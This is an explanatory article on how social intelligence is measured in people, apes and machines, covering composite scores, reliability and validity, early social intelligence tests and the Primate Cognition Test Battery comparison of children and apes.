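# Measuring social intelligence in people, animals and machines by combining traits and tasks

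## What social intelligence tests measure and how they combine scores

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other agents and to act well among them. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a chimpanzee or a computer program. Psychologists have tried to measure this ability in people since the 1920s, and researchers later built measures for apes, groups of people working together, game-playing programs and language models. In most of these measures, the testers pick several traits or tasks that they think reflect social intelligence, score each one, and merge the scores into a single number. The number's meaning depends on which traits or tasks they chose, how much each one counted, and how they think these relate to social intelligence.

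The philosopher John Dewey wrote of social intelligence in 1909, according to *Social Intelligence and Nonverbal Communication*, but the classic definition comes from the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, a magazine article for general readers, Thorndike (1920) divided intelligence into three kinds. Mechanical intelligence deals with things, abstract intelligence with ideas and symbols, and social intelligence with people. He described social intelligence as "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", and added that it means acting "wisely in human relations". He observed that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of it. The article illustrates social intelligence with such examples but reports no measurements of it.

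The definition includes both understanding people and acting wisely among them, and someone may be good at one and poor at the other. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, a review of eight decades of tests, call these the cognitive and behavioural components. The only later definition they found that specifies both is Vernon's (1933). Moss and Hunt (1927) included only behaviour, which they described as getting along with others, while Wedeck (1947) included only understanding, which he described as judging feelings, moods and motives correctly. A test based on Wedeck's definition can use photographs of faces, but one based on Moss and Hunt's requires watching people deal with somebody.

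Acting well among others is also different from being sociable. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) defines social intelligence as expected performance among other agents. It excludes traits such as generosity, openness and extroversion, which need not improve performance. A bargainer who concedes every point, for example, may be pleasant company but gain nothing. Thorndike drew a similar distinction. He listed co-operativeness among the qualities that a psychologist might compare with intelligence, and remarked that a successful politician would commonly have done well as a confidence man. It is hard to decide what counts as doing well. A game's rewards define success, but in ordinary life people can disagree about whether someone who won a negotiation and lost a friend acted wisely.

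### From a construct to a single number

Social intelligence is what psychologists call a construct, an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly. To measure it, they first name traits that they take to be parts of it, such as recognising emotions or settling disputes. They then devise a task for each trait, such as matching photographed faces to emotions. Most tasks contain many items, and the marks for these items add up to a task score. Finally, the testers combine the task scores into a composite score, one number for the whole construct.

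Each step rests on a judgement, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo think the early ones are the weakest. They argue that none of the usual verbal definitions is precise enough to yield a measuring procedure. Researchers adopted tasks such as making eye contact or recognising oneself in a mirror because decades of experiments had associated them with social behaviour, and no definition implies them. These tasks may still track social intelligence, but the case for using them has to come from evidence gathered after they were adopted.

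The last step is to calculate a composite score, which Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define as a linearly weighted sum of component scores, where a weight is the share of influence each component gets. Task scores usually come in different units, so testers often standardise them first by subtracting the average score of a reference group and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores spread. In Thorndike's example of this scale, a boy with an intelligence of "−1.5 S.D." is one and a half standard deviations below the average for his age.

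Suppose a face-matching task has 40 items, with a group average of 28 and a standard deviation of 4. Observers also rate each person in a role-played dispute from 0 to 10, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Person A matches 34 faces and gets a 5 for the dispute. The standardised scores are (34 − 28) / 4 = 1.5 and (5 − 6) / 2 = −0.5, and their average is 0.5. Person B matches 26 faces and gets a 9 for the dispute, so the standardised scores are −0.5 and 1.5, and their average is also 0.5.

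| | Faces | Dispute | Composite, equal weights | Composite, faces weighted 75%, dispute 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Person B | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

With equal weights, the two people tie, although one reads faces well and handles disputes poorly and the other does the reverse. An ability profile would show that difference because it leaves the scores uncombined. With unequal weights, person A comes out well ahead, although neither person's abilities have changed. Averaging the raw marks would also weight the tasks unequally, because the face task's marks spread more widely and would therefore count for more.

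An average of standardised scores has a smaller spread than the individual scores unless the tasks correlate perfectly. If two tasks correlate at 0.3, their equally weighted composite has a standard deviation of about 0.81, so a composite of 0.5 lies about 0.62 standard deviations above the mean. Standardised scores also depend on the reference group. A program that scores 1.5 against a sample of adults might score −1 against a sample of other programs for the same answers.

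### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated measurement gives the same result. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) lists what may vary between repetitions: the occasion, the edition of the test and the rater. In classical test theory, the oldest of the standard frameworks, an observed score is the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in observed scores that is due to variation in true scores. If the face task above has a reliability of 0.75, its standard error of measurement is 4 × √(1 − 0.75), or 2 items. Person A's score of 34 could easily have been 32 or 36 on another day.

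A tester has to decide what counts as a repetition, and Lee and Harris stress that no answer is universally correct. They describe an investigator who wants to know whether candidates keep their rank order with new questions on a later date, but reports only coefficient alpha, which is computed from the agreement among items in one sitting. Alpha omits the variation between dates, so it probably overstates the reliability. Scores on a social test, unlike those on a vocabulary test, also vary with the other people involved. If person A handles the dispute badly with one partner and well with the next, a tester may treat the difference as error and average over many partners, or may conclude that skill with one sort of partner is different from skill with another.

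Validity is how far a score reflects the intended construct, all of it and nothing else. It belongs to an interpretation of the score for some purpose, and a test has no validity in the abstract. A face-matching score may support a claim about recognising emotions and give no support at all to a claim about leading a team. Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence:

- Content: experts judge whether the tasks cover the construct and stay within it.
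- Response processes: researchers study how people reach their answers, for example whether they read the expression in a photograph or exploit a clue in the wording of the options.
- Internal structure: the scores on different tasks should relate to one another as the theory of the construct predicts.
- Relations to other measures: the score should agree with other tests of the same construct, agree less with tests of different constructs, and predict outcomes such as success in real negotiations.

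A measure can fail by leaving out part of what it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. Thorndike, who foresaw this problem, suggested showing children photographs and asking which lady is worried, but doubted that pictures could safely stand in for real situations. He wrote that social intelligence needs "human beings to respond to", time to adapt, and the use of face, voice and gesture, so "it eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory".

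A measure can also fail because other abilities affect its scores, a problem called construct-irrelevant variance. Early written tests for people, for example, rewarded verbal ability. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe the same problem in games for several artificial agents, where many capabilities other than social intelligence "contaminate the results". Repeating the test will not reveal the problem, because difficult wording lowers a poor reader's score every time. Lee and Harris point out that this kind of bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability.

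Fixing one problem tends to make the other worse. A test that uses a live conversation covers more of what Thorndike meant by social intelligence than one that uses a photograph, but it also draws on fluency, memory and knowledge of the topic. If a tester removes those demands, the result is similar to the photograph test.

### Two readings of a composite score

Evidence about internal structure usually comes from factor analysis. The analyst starts with the correlations between tasks, which measure how far people who do well on one task also do well on another. The analyst then looks for a small number of unobserved dimensions, called factors, that would account for those correlations. In the simplest case there is a single factor, and each person's standardised score on a task equals their level on the factor times a number called the task's loading, plus a remainder specific to that task.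 The correlation between two tasks should then equal the product of their loadings, so three tasks with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The analyst estimates the loadings from the observed correlations and, given enough tasks, checks how well the model reproduces the data.

A factor that fits the data is a statistical summary, and people interpret such summaries in two ways. Both appear in a passage where Thorndike writes that, when we rate someone's intelligence, we strike "a sort of average" of the person's abilities but have in mind the "source or cause" of that average. On the common-cause reading, an underlying ability produces the scores, much as an infection produces both a fever and a cough. On the index reading, the chosen scores define the quantity. A consumer price index works this way. Statisticians choose a basket of goods and a weight for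 each, then calculate an index that summarizes prices but does not cause them.

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, explain why it matters whether a score reflects a common cause or is an index. If a common cause exists, the tasks are exchangeable, so testers can swap one suitable task for another and still measure the same thing, with more or less precision. With an index, a different set of tasks defines a different quantity, just as a price index that includes rent differs from one that leaves it out.

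The common-cause reading therefore needs more evidence. The tasks must correlate, a factor model must fit, and different sets of tasks should put people in much the same order, but even all of this would not prove a common cause. Whenever every task correlates positively with every other, a general factor follows mathematically, whatever produced the correlations. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom favour an explanation called mutualism, in which separate abilities strengthen one another as a person develops. A child who reads faces well may have more conversations, which give practice in reading faces. Face reading and conversational skill would then correlate without a single ability causing both. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, adds that a shared test format can also produce the pattern of a common factor. To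 argue for a common cause, researchers need an independent way to identify it. For example, they could locate a mental process and show that altering it changes the scores on all the tasks.

The parts of an index need not correlate, and low correlations may even be desirable if the parts measure different things. Its makers do have to justify the list of tasks and the weights, and to show how much the results change when they drop a task or change a weight. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom regard the choice as pragmatic, and consider the best index to be the one that best predicts the outcomes people care about. Critics doubt that this is measurement. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* (2013) calls the procedure "measurement by fiat", because some authority decrees what the construct consists of, and according to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning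 of Formative Constructs* (2018) most methodologists who have written on the question now reject it. The objection is much stronger against someone who presents an index as the discovery of an ability than against someone who publishes the formula and claims only that the result predicts something useful.

### Comparing different groups and kinds of system

A test has measurement invariance if test takers of equal ability have equal expected scores, whatever their group or kind of system. Without it, the same score can mean different things for different groups. For example, if two people are equally good at settling disputes, but one can expect a lower score because the written test is in their second language, the test lacks invariance between native and non-native readers. A gap between two groups' average scores does not by itself show that a test lacks invariance, because the groups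 may differ in ability.

Analysts commonly check for invariance by fitting the same factor model to each group. They test whether the same tasks belong to the same factor, then whether the loadings match, and then whether people at the same level on the factor get the same average score on each task. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* (2026) applies this kind of check to a composite built by counting words, which other researchers had been comparing across firms, sectors and years. It also cautions that a result about the factor model does not automatically apply to the composite score people use, and this caution holds for social tests too. For an index, the more direct check is whether equal scores predict equal outcomes in both groups.

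This condition is harder to meet when comparing machines with people than when comparing any two groups of people. A language model whose training data included a test's questions and answers can get a high score without the ability that a person would need for the same score. A program that handles other agents skilfully can also get a low score because it cannot process the photographs. Testers also cannot assume that a factor model from research on people applies to machines. A factor found among a thousand adults describes how those adults differ from one another, and scores on the same tasks may not correlate in the same way across a thousand programs. To find out, researchers would have to test many different programs and analyse their scores separately from people's.

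## Early tests for people and the overlap with verbal ability

In the 1920s, psychologists at George Washington University turned Thorndike's idea into a pencil-and-paper test. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test was one of the first broad measures of social intelligence, and testers were still using it in the early 1960s, according to *History, Her Story*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science. Its authors, who included Moss and Hunt, wanted to measure the ability to get along with others. Weis and Süß list five subtests in a revised short form:

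- Judgment in Social Situations: find a solution to a social problem.
- Memory for Names and Faces: pick out previously studied photographs from a larger set.
- Observation of Human Behavior: mark statements about how people behave as true or false.
- Recognition of the Mental States Behind Words: read a statement and choose which of four emotions or mental states it reflects.
- Sense of Humor: choose the best ending for a joke.

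None of these tasks requires the test taker to get along with anybody. Four of the five are written and the memory task uses pictures, so a poor reader is at a disadvantage on most of the test.

The subtests yield one overall score. In 1927, Moss and Hunt analyzed the scores of 7,000 people in a Scientific American article, *Are You Socially Intelligent?* A sample that large shows very precisely how one person's score compares with everyone else's, but not which ability produced it. The scores were also reliable. *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct* (Weis, 2008) lists a correlation of 0.89 between two sittings and 0.88 between the odd and even items. Psychologists soon began to argue about what the test measured.

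Many suspected that the test mostly measured academic intelligence, the field's term for the reasoning, vocabulary and number skills in conventional intelligence tests. The overall score correlated at 0.69 with academic intelligence, and some validation studies found correlations of up to 0.70 with its verbal part. Correlations with other social tests were much lower. Weis lists 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04 between the Judgment subtest and three later social tests, and 0.06 between the mental states subtest and a test of matching facial expressions.

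Robert Thorndike, Edward Thorndike's son, took up the question with Stein in 1937. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, count their paper among a run of early studies in which the social measures correlated weakly with one another and strongly with academic measures. Interest in the subject faded for decades. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, quote the psychometrician Lee Cronbach, who called this line of research "fruitless" in the 1960s.

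Adding up the subtests probably made the overlap worse. Suppose each of five subtests correlates at 0.35 with a vocabulary test and with each of the other subtests, which is close to the averages Weis lists for some of the real subtests. The sum of the five standardised scores then correlates with vocabulary at (5 × 0.35) / √(5 + 20 × 0.35), or about 0.51. The correlation rises because whatever the subtests share builds up in the sum, while whatever is peculiar to one subtest tends to cancel out. This makes a composite score useful when the subtests share social ability, but if they mainly share a demand for reading, the composite measures reading better than any single subtest does.

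Daniel Keating's 1978 study became the standard citation for sceptics of a separate social intelligence. Keating gave people three academic tests, some verbal and some not, and three social tests. One of the social tests was the Chapin Social Insight Test, in which the test taker reads about a social problem and picks the most intelligent explanation or solution. If social intelligence were a separate ability, the social tests should have correlated more highly with one another than with the academic tests. They did not, and factor analysis found no coherent social factor. Keating concluded that the supposed domain "lacks empirical coherency" (quoted by Kang and colleagues). However, all three social tests were in words, so the result could mean that people have no separate social ability, or only that written tests are a poor way to find one.

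### Crossing abilities with test formats

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske had proposed a way to tell these possibilities apart in 1959. Their multitrait-multimethod design measures at least two traits, each by the same set of at least two methods. Tests of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than tests of different traits do, even those that share a method.

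The table below gives invented correlations for a small design with two abilities and two formats.

| | Social, written | Social, pictures | Academic, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, pictures | 0.15 | | |
| Academic, written | 0.55 | 0.25 | |
| Academic, pictures | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The academic tests pass because they correlate at 0.60 with each other across formats, more than either does with any social test. The social tests fail because they correlate at only 0.15 with each other, while the written one correlates at 0.55 with the written academic test. A researcher who had used only the two written tests would have found the 0.55 correlation and might have concluded that social and academic intelligence were much the same. If the social test had used pictures instead, the correlation would have been 0.25, and the researcher might have claimed to have found a new ability.

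Several of the studies that seemed to establish a separate social intelligence have this second flaw. Kang and colleagues point out that these studies paired written academic tests, which have right and wrong answers, with other kinds of social measures, such as questionnaires on which people rated their own social skills. A low correlation between the two might come from the difference in method. Brown and Anthony (1990), whose study Weis and Süß describe, collected academic test scores, self-ratings and peer ratings, and their factor analysis found one factor for each source.

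### Correcting for unreliable tests

Low reliability can also make two abilities look more distinct than they are. In classical test theory, random errors on one test do not correlate with anything on the other, so they increase the spread of scores on each test without changing how much the two sets of scores vary together. This lowers the correlation. To estimate the correlation between the true scores, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

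If the written social test in the table has a reliability of 0.70 and the written academic test has a reliability of 0.80, their corrected correlation is 0.55 / √(0.70 × 0.80), or about 0.73. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so the true scores share about 54% of their variance, compared with 30% for the raw scores. If the social test made of pictures has a reliability of 0.60, correction raises the correlation between the two social tests from 0.15 to only about 0.23, a smaller increase than the one between the written social and academic tests.

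The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much of the George Washington test the academic tests left unexplained. With the test's reported reliability of 0.88 and an assumed 0.90 for the academic tests, the correlation of 0.69 rises to about 0.78, so the true scores would share about 60% of their variance. The other 40% could reflect social ability, but it could equally reflect memory for faces or taste in jokes.

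The accuracy of a corrected correlation depends on the reliabilities used to compute it, which can vary widely: Weis lists values of 0.42 and 0.84 for the Chapin test from two studies. The formula also assumes that errors on the two tests are unrelated, which may be untrue if people take both in one sitting when they are tired. It does not remove the effect of shared format, because the effect of poor reading counts as part of the true score.

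### Results that favour a separate ability

The psychologist J. P. Guilford made the most ambitious attempt to get away from written tests. His model divided the intellect into 120 abilities, 30 of which dealt with other people's behaviour. He and Maureen O'Sullivan published a test of six of these 30 in 1966 and a test of four in 1976. Most of the tasks use photographs or cartoons. In Expression Grouping, for example, test takers see three faces and choose a fourth that belongs with them. The only verbal task in the 1976 version is Social Translations. Test takers are given a remark, such as a parent telling a child "I don't think so", and pick the pair of people, such as a student and a teacher, between whom the same words would mean something different.

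O'Sullivan and Guilford reported no substantial correlations with general intellectual abilities, but later results showed more overlap. Riggio and colleagues (1991) gave the four-part test alongside academic measures. The four social tasks correlated with one another at 0.28 to 0.44. Social Translations correlated with verbal academic measures at 0.43 to 0.52, about equal to or above the highest correlation among the social tasks. Expression Grouping correlated less with verbal measures, at 0.19 to 0.29, as expected of a test without words. All four tasks still fell on the same factor as the vocabulary test. Low reliability may account for some of Expression Grouping's apparent independence, since one study found a reliability of only 0.20.

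Other researchers dropped written questions and watched how people behaved. Ford and Tisak (1983) had judges rate people's conduct in an interview, and found that the social measures formed a factor separate from academic intelligence. Frederiksen and colleagues (1984) asked people to play a doctor interviewing a patient. Performance had few substantial correlations with academic tests, and some of these were negative. Weis and Süß see the negative correlations as a problem for calling this skill an intelligence, because mental abilities normally correlate positively with one another. A new intelligence has to overlap with the established ones to some extent, but it is hard to say how much overlap is too much.

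In the 1990s researchers began to combine Campbell and Fiske's design with confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates separate factors for abilities and formats and tests how well the whole model fits. Jeanne Day and colleagues ran most of these studies. In the first, Wong and colleagues (1995) estimated that, after allowing for format, social perception correlated more strongly with academic intelligence (0.67) than with skilled behaviour in a first conversation with someone of the opposite sex (0.54). The second study separated social insight and social knowledge from academic intelligence, but could not separate social perception from social insight.

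Kang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on these studies, report correlations of 0.30 to 0.63 among social abilities and 0.13 to 0.79 between social and academic abilities. Ranges that overlap this much do not satisfy Campbell and Fiske's rule. Kang and colleagues still conclude that the two kinds of ability can be told apart, because models that merged all of them into a single factor did not fit the data. This is a weaker standard, since two abilities that correlate at 0.79 may still be statistically distinguishable, even though a tester who had measured one would know most of what there was to know about the other.

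The clearest evidence for separate social abilities comes from *Reviving the search for social intelligence* (Weis and Süß, 2007). They tested 118 high school and first-year psychology students on social understanding, social memory and social knowledge, using written, pictorial and video tasks and no self-ratings. A model with three correlated ability factors and one factor for written material fitted well. The three abilities correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.50. Their correlations with academic intelligence were generally low, except for social memory, and even the memory tests shared some variance that academic intelligence did not explain.

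The model also fitted when Weis and Süß placed a general social intelligence factor above the three abilities, but this adds little evidence that such a factor exists. A general factor with loadings of 0.73 for understanding, 0.61 for memory and 0.68 for knowledge reproduces the three correlations exactly, but one could be found to do the same for almost any three moderate positive correlations. Testing the general factor would require at least a fourth social ability.

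The individual tests agreed much less than the factors did. According to Weis, the Chapin test correlated at 0.22 with Social Translations, at 0.15 with a video test and at 0.06 with a test of emotions in faces, although all four were meant to measure social understanding. Unreliability explains part of the weak agreement. Correcting for it, with the lower reliability figure of 0.42 for the Chapin test and the reported 0.38 for the video test, raises their correlation from 0.15 to about 0.38, which is still modest for two measures of one ability. A factor can summarise what such tests share, but a score on any one test gives little information about it.

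### Emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions, is more widely accepted than social intelligence. Bryan and Mayer describe it as an accepted member of the broad abilities, such as verbal comprehension and visual reasoning, that most researchers place beneath general intelligence. Their meta-analysis pooled 2,322 correlations from 87 studies, using only tests with correct and incorrect answers. It compared abilities centred on people (social, emotional and personal intelligence) with abilities centred on things, such as reasoning about numbers and shapes. Bryan and Mayer conclude that the two groups are clearly distinct.

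This is much stronger evidence than any single study of a hundred students, but it bears on a slightly different question from Robert Thorndike and Stein's. Bryan and Mayer put verbal ability in a middle category, because words are about both people and things. An ability can be quite distinct from mentally rotating shapes and still overlap heavily with vocabulary. In an early test battery for emotional intelligence that Kang and colleagues review, the factors correlated at 0.33 to 0.49 with one another and at 0.16 to 0.40 with verbal intelligence. According to Weis, the subtests of its successor, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, sometimes correlate more strongly with verbal intelligence than with one another.

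It is also hard to decide which answers are correct, because nobody can look up how much sadness a face expresses the way they can look up a word's meaning. The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test therefore often uses consensus scoring, in which an answer earns credit in proportion to the share of people who chose it. Weis points out that this can reward mistakes on hard questions. If only 20% of people see the right answer and everyone else makes the same mistake, the perceptive minority get 0.20 and the rest get 0.80. Experts can supply the answer key instead, but scores based on a panel of 21 experts correlated at 0.96 with the consensus scores. A third method is to ask the person in the photograph or recording what they felt, and to score test takers by how close they come. Weis considers this the most objective of the three, although people may misreport their own feelings. The choice of method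 can change who scores highest. Mayer and Geher found an average correlation of only about 0.30 between consensus scores and scores based on what the person shown or recorded reported feeling.

### Do tests of theory of mind agree?

Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want, know or intend, is narrower than social intelligence, so it might seem more likely to be a single ability. Researchers first developed tests of it for children and have since given them to adults and language models. In the best-known kind of test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and somebody else moves it while the character is away. The test taker has to say where the character will look for it.

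*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* explains why scores on such tests should correlate. To predict where a character will look for an object, a person has to combine what the character saw, believes and wants. The same reasoning accounts for the character's surprise when the object isn't there. Tests about beliefs, desires or emotions therefore draw on one connected set of ideas, whatever their format.

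The evidence that tests of social intelligence measure a common ability is thin. *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, a study of visual perception, reports results from two such tests given to 54 adults and 35 children. In one, people judge a person's state of mind from a photograph of the eyes. The other has separate items on mental states and on physical events. Scores on the eyes test correlated at 0.42 with the mental items and 0.35 with the physical items, a difference well within chance for 89 people. Adults also did better than children on the eyes test, so some of the correlation may reflect age.

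Tests of reading faces, voices and gestures show even less agreement. Two well-established tests, the Profile of Nonverbal Sensitivity and the Communication of Affect Receiving Ability Test, correlated at 0.04 in one study and 0.16 in another, according to Weis. The Profile, however, correlated at 0.50 with tests of recognising emotions, so some of these tests overlap considerably. Davies and colleagues (1998) found a correlation of −0.09 between a video test of social perception and a test of perceiving emotions in faces. A tester who swapped one of these tests for another would rank people quite differently, which should not happen if the scores have a common cause.

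Part of the trouble may be that researchers use several names for this ability, each with a slightly different focus. According to *At the heart of human communication*, "social understanding" often includes recognising feelings, "folk psychology" concerns how people's lasting traits and personal histories influence what they do, and "theory of mind" generally means attributing mental states to oneself and others. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, report that after some 40 years of research there is still much debate about whether theory of mind is a single entity.

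### One social ability or several

There is reasonably good evidence that people have several partly separate social abilities. The better-designed studies keep finding more than one, and these are moderately correlated. The evidence for a single underlying ability is weak, because tests with the same label often give different results, and part of their agreement comes from reading ability or a shared format. For people, it is therefore safer to treat a composite social score as an index than as a measure of one ability, and its makers have to show that it predicts how well someone does in social situations.

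Few researchers have checked this, and their results conflict. Keating found that social tests predicted effective social functioning no better than academic tests did. Sources disagree about his measure of social functioning, which Weis and Süß describe as reports by peers, and Kang and colleagues as an index derived from a personality questionnaire. In Ford and Tisak's study, the social measures explained 18% of the variation in judges' ratings of the interview, against 13% for academic tests. The advantage is small, and some of the social measures were themselves ratings of social skill, made by the person or by others, which may partly explain why they predicted the judges' ratings.

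## Comparing apes and children with one battery of tasks

Most social intelligence tests for people use words, so apes cannot take them. To compare apes with humans, researchers use tasks such as finding hidden food with the help of a gesture. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) assembled 16 such tasks into the Primate Cognition Test Battery and gave it to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children.

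The comparison was meant to decide between two accounts of how human intelligence differs from that of other apes. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with one another, and that these skills later help children acquire their other skills. It predicts that at some age before schooling, children will be no better than apes at dealing with objects but already much better at dealing with other individuals.

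### The tasks and the samples

Ten of the tasks belong to the physical domain, whose scales are space, quantities and causality. A subject might have to track a reward as its container moves, pick the larger of two amounts, or work out from a rattling noise where food is hidden. The other six belong to the social domain, whose scales are social learning, communication and theory of mind.

In most tasks the experimenter sat at a table and faced the subject through a window or a mesh panel. In the comprehension task, part of the communication scale, she hid a reward, waited until the subject was facing her, and then indicated the hiding place by looking at it, pointing to it or putting a marker on it. The subject chose a place, if necessary by poking a finger through one of three holes in the window. The experimenter varied the hiding place, so always choosing the same side would work no better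 than guessing.

The social learning task had three trials, each with a different apparatus. The experimenter demonstrated the solution to a simple but not obvious problem, and then the subject had a turn. In the gaze-following task, which counts towards theory of mind, the experimenter looked towards a target, and observers checked on video whether the subject looked the same way. In some of the nine trials she turned her head and eyes, in some only her eyes, and in some she had her back to the subject.

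The subjects were 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 children from a medium-sized German city. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and the orangutans 3 to 10. The children were all within two months of two and a half years old and had been talking for about a year. None of the subjects had seen the tasks before. Each subject completed the battery in three to five hours, spread over several days.

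### From task scores to domain averages

Each task score is the proportion of correct responses. The published figures match the results of averaging the task scores within each scale, then averaging the three scale scores within each domain, with equal weights at both steps.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical domain** | **0.68** | **0.68** | **0.59** |
| Space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
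| Quantities | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causality | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| **Social domain** | **0.74** | **0.36** | **0.33** |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Children and chimpanzees tied in the physical domain, but children scored about twice as high as either ape species in the social domain. They did better on five of the six social tasks. On the sixth, which required pointing to the cup containing a reward, all three species scored between 0.72 and 0.74.

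The size of the social gap depends heavily on how the tasks are weighted. Social learning made up only 3 of the 35 social trials but counted for a third of the domain average. The chimpanzees solved an average of 0.3 of the three social learning problems, so at least two-thirds of them solved none. If all six social tasks counted equally, the gap between children and chimpanzees would shrink from 0.38 to 0.28. Without social learning, the children would still be clearly ahead, but the gap would be 0.20, about half its original size.

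The tie in the physical domain is less robust because it depends on a single trial, in which the subject had to use a stick to pull in a reward. In that trial, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children, and it makes up a twelfth of the physical average. Without it, the children would score about 0.73 and the chimpanzees 0.67. Guessing may also hide part of a physical difference. When there are two options, a subject who doesn't know the answer still gets half the trials right, so a difference of 0.2 in how often subjects know the answer produces a difference of only 0.1 in their scores. Guessing could succeed on 90% of the physical tasks but 33% of the social ones. The social gap remains larger than the physical one under any of these weightings, but the evidence that children and chimpanzees have equal physical skills is weaker than the two identical averages suggest.

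### What the social average has to mean

Herrmann and colleagues took the results as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Their inference holds only if the average score on the social tasks measures skill in dealing with others, and does so equally well in apes and children (measurement invariance). The social tasks must also have nothing else in common that might favour children.

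The children also beat both ape species on three of the four causality tasks, all except the one with the stick. When the clue was a noise made by hidden food, for example, the children scored 0.85 and the chimpanzees 0.61. Herrmann and colleagues therefore raised the possibility that humans differ from apes in their ability to reason about hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts and intentions. They suggested that this ability may have evolved first for understanding people and spread to objects later, but the battery cannot test that.

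The choice of social tasks also matters. Herrmann and colleagues chose skills that young children need to take part in a culture, and acknowledged that another battery could have given different results. In the review *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, Tomasello (2022), who helped design the battery, concludes that apes understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others and use this understanding when competing with them. None of the six social tasks involves competition. The social average is therefore best read as a measure of skills for joining human culture, and an ape could score poorly on it while still being expert at dealing with its own group.

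### Whether the tasks form the intended domains

To find out whether the tasks in a domain measure one ability, researchers have to compare individuals of the same species, because a comparison of averages cannot show this. Herrmann, Hernandez-Lloreda and colleagues did this in 2010 in *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees*, using the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 children on 15 tasks.

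The children's scores fitted three factors: one for spatial tasks, one for other physical tasks and one for social tasks. The chimpanzees' scores fitted only two, a spatial factor and one other, with no separate social factor. So the tasks did not divide into the two intended domains in either species, though the children's results came closer because their social tasks formed a separate group.

The 2010 paper presents this finding as further evidence that humans evolved specialised social skills. But the finding also makes the 2007 averages harder to interpret. If chimpanzees have no distinct social ability that they use across the social tasks, their average of 0.36 cannot measure the same ability as the children's 0.74. The averages would still show that children do better on this set of tasks, but not how much the two species differ in a shared ability.

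The missing factor may also be due to low reliability, since several tasks had four trials or fewer, which may have weakened the correlations. Age could also have affected the comparison. The children were almost exactly the same age, whereas the chimpanzees ranged from infants to adults, so skills that improve together with age could have merged into one factor in the chimpanzees' results. A second study gives some support to the original finding. Wobber and colleagues (2014) gave 14 related tasks to young children, chimpanzees and bonobos, and found closer links among social skills in the children than in the apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020).

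### Rearing and testing conditions

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that nobody can attribute the gap to evolution, because the apes and children differed in much more than species. They reviewed nine comparisons of apes and children for five confounds: test setting, relevant earlier experience, how researchers found their subjects, procedure, and age. They report finding all five in the 2007 study. For example, even the youngest apes in that study were older than the children.

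Earlier experience is the most serious of these. The children had spent two and a half years among people who point at things, look at them and hand them over. Most captive apes see far fewer such gestures. Leavens and colleagues note that human infants need about nine months to learn to follow a point to something nearby, and almost twice as long for something behind them. In an earlier study of pointing, children did better than apes on average, but the only two apes with a comparable upbringing, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, performed about as well as the children. Two animals are little evidence about a whole species, but their results show that an average over apes with different histories can hide what some of them can do.

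Leavens and colleagues compare this to early intelligence testing in the US Army. Recruits who had lived in the country longer scored higher, and one of the researchers attributed this to the supposedly inferior stock of recent immigrants, but the newcomers simply knew less English and fewer American customs. A language model and a person taking the same test also have very different histories.

The human experimenters may also have put the apes at a disadvantage. De Waal, Boesch, Horner and Whiten (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, pointed out that only the children were tested by a member of their own species. The children also received spoken instructions and had a parent beside them, who might have given unintended cues. De Waal and colleagues argued that being tested by an unfamiliar species matters little when the problem is about objects but a great deal when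 it is about the experimenter's behaviour. They cited studies in which apes learned well from other apes, or from people they had bonded with.

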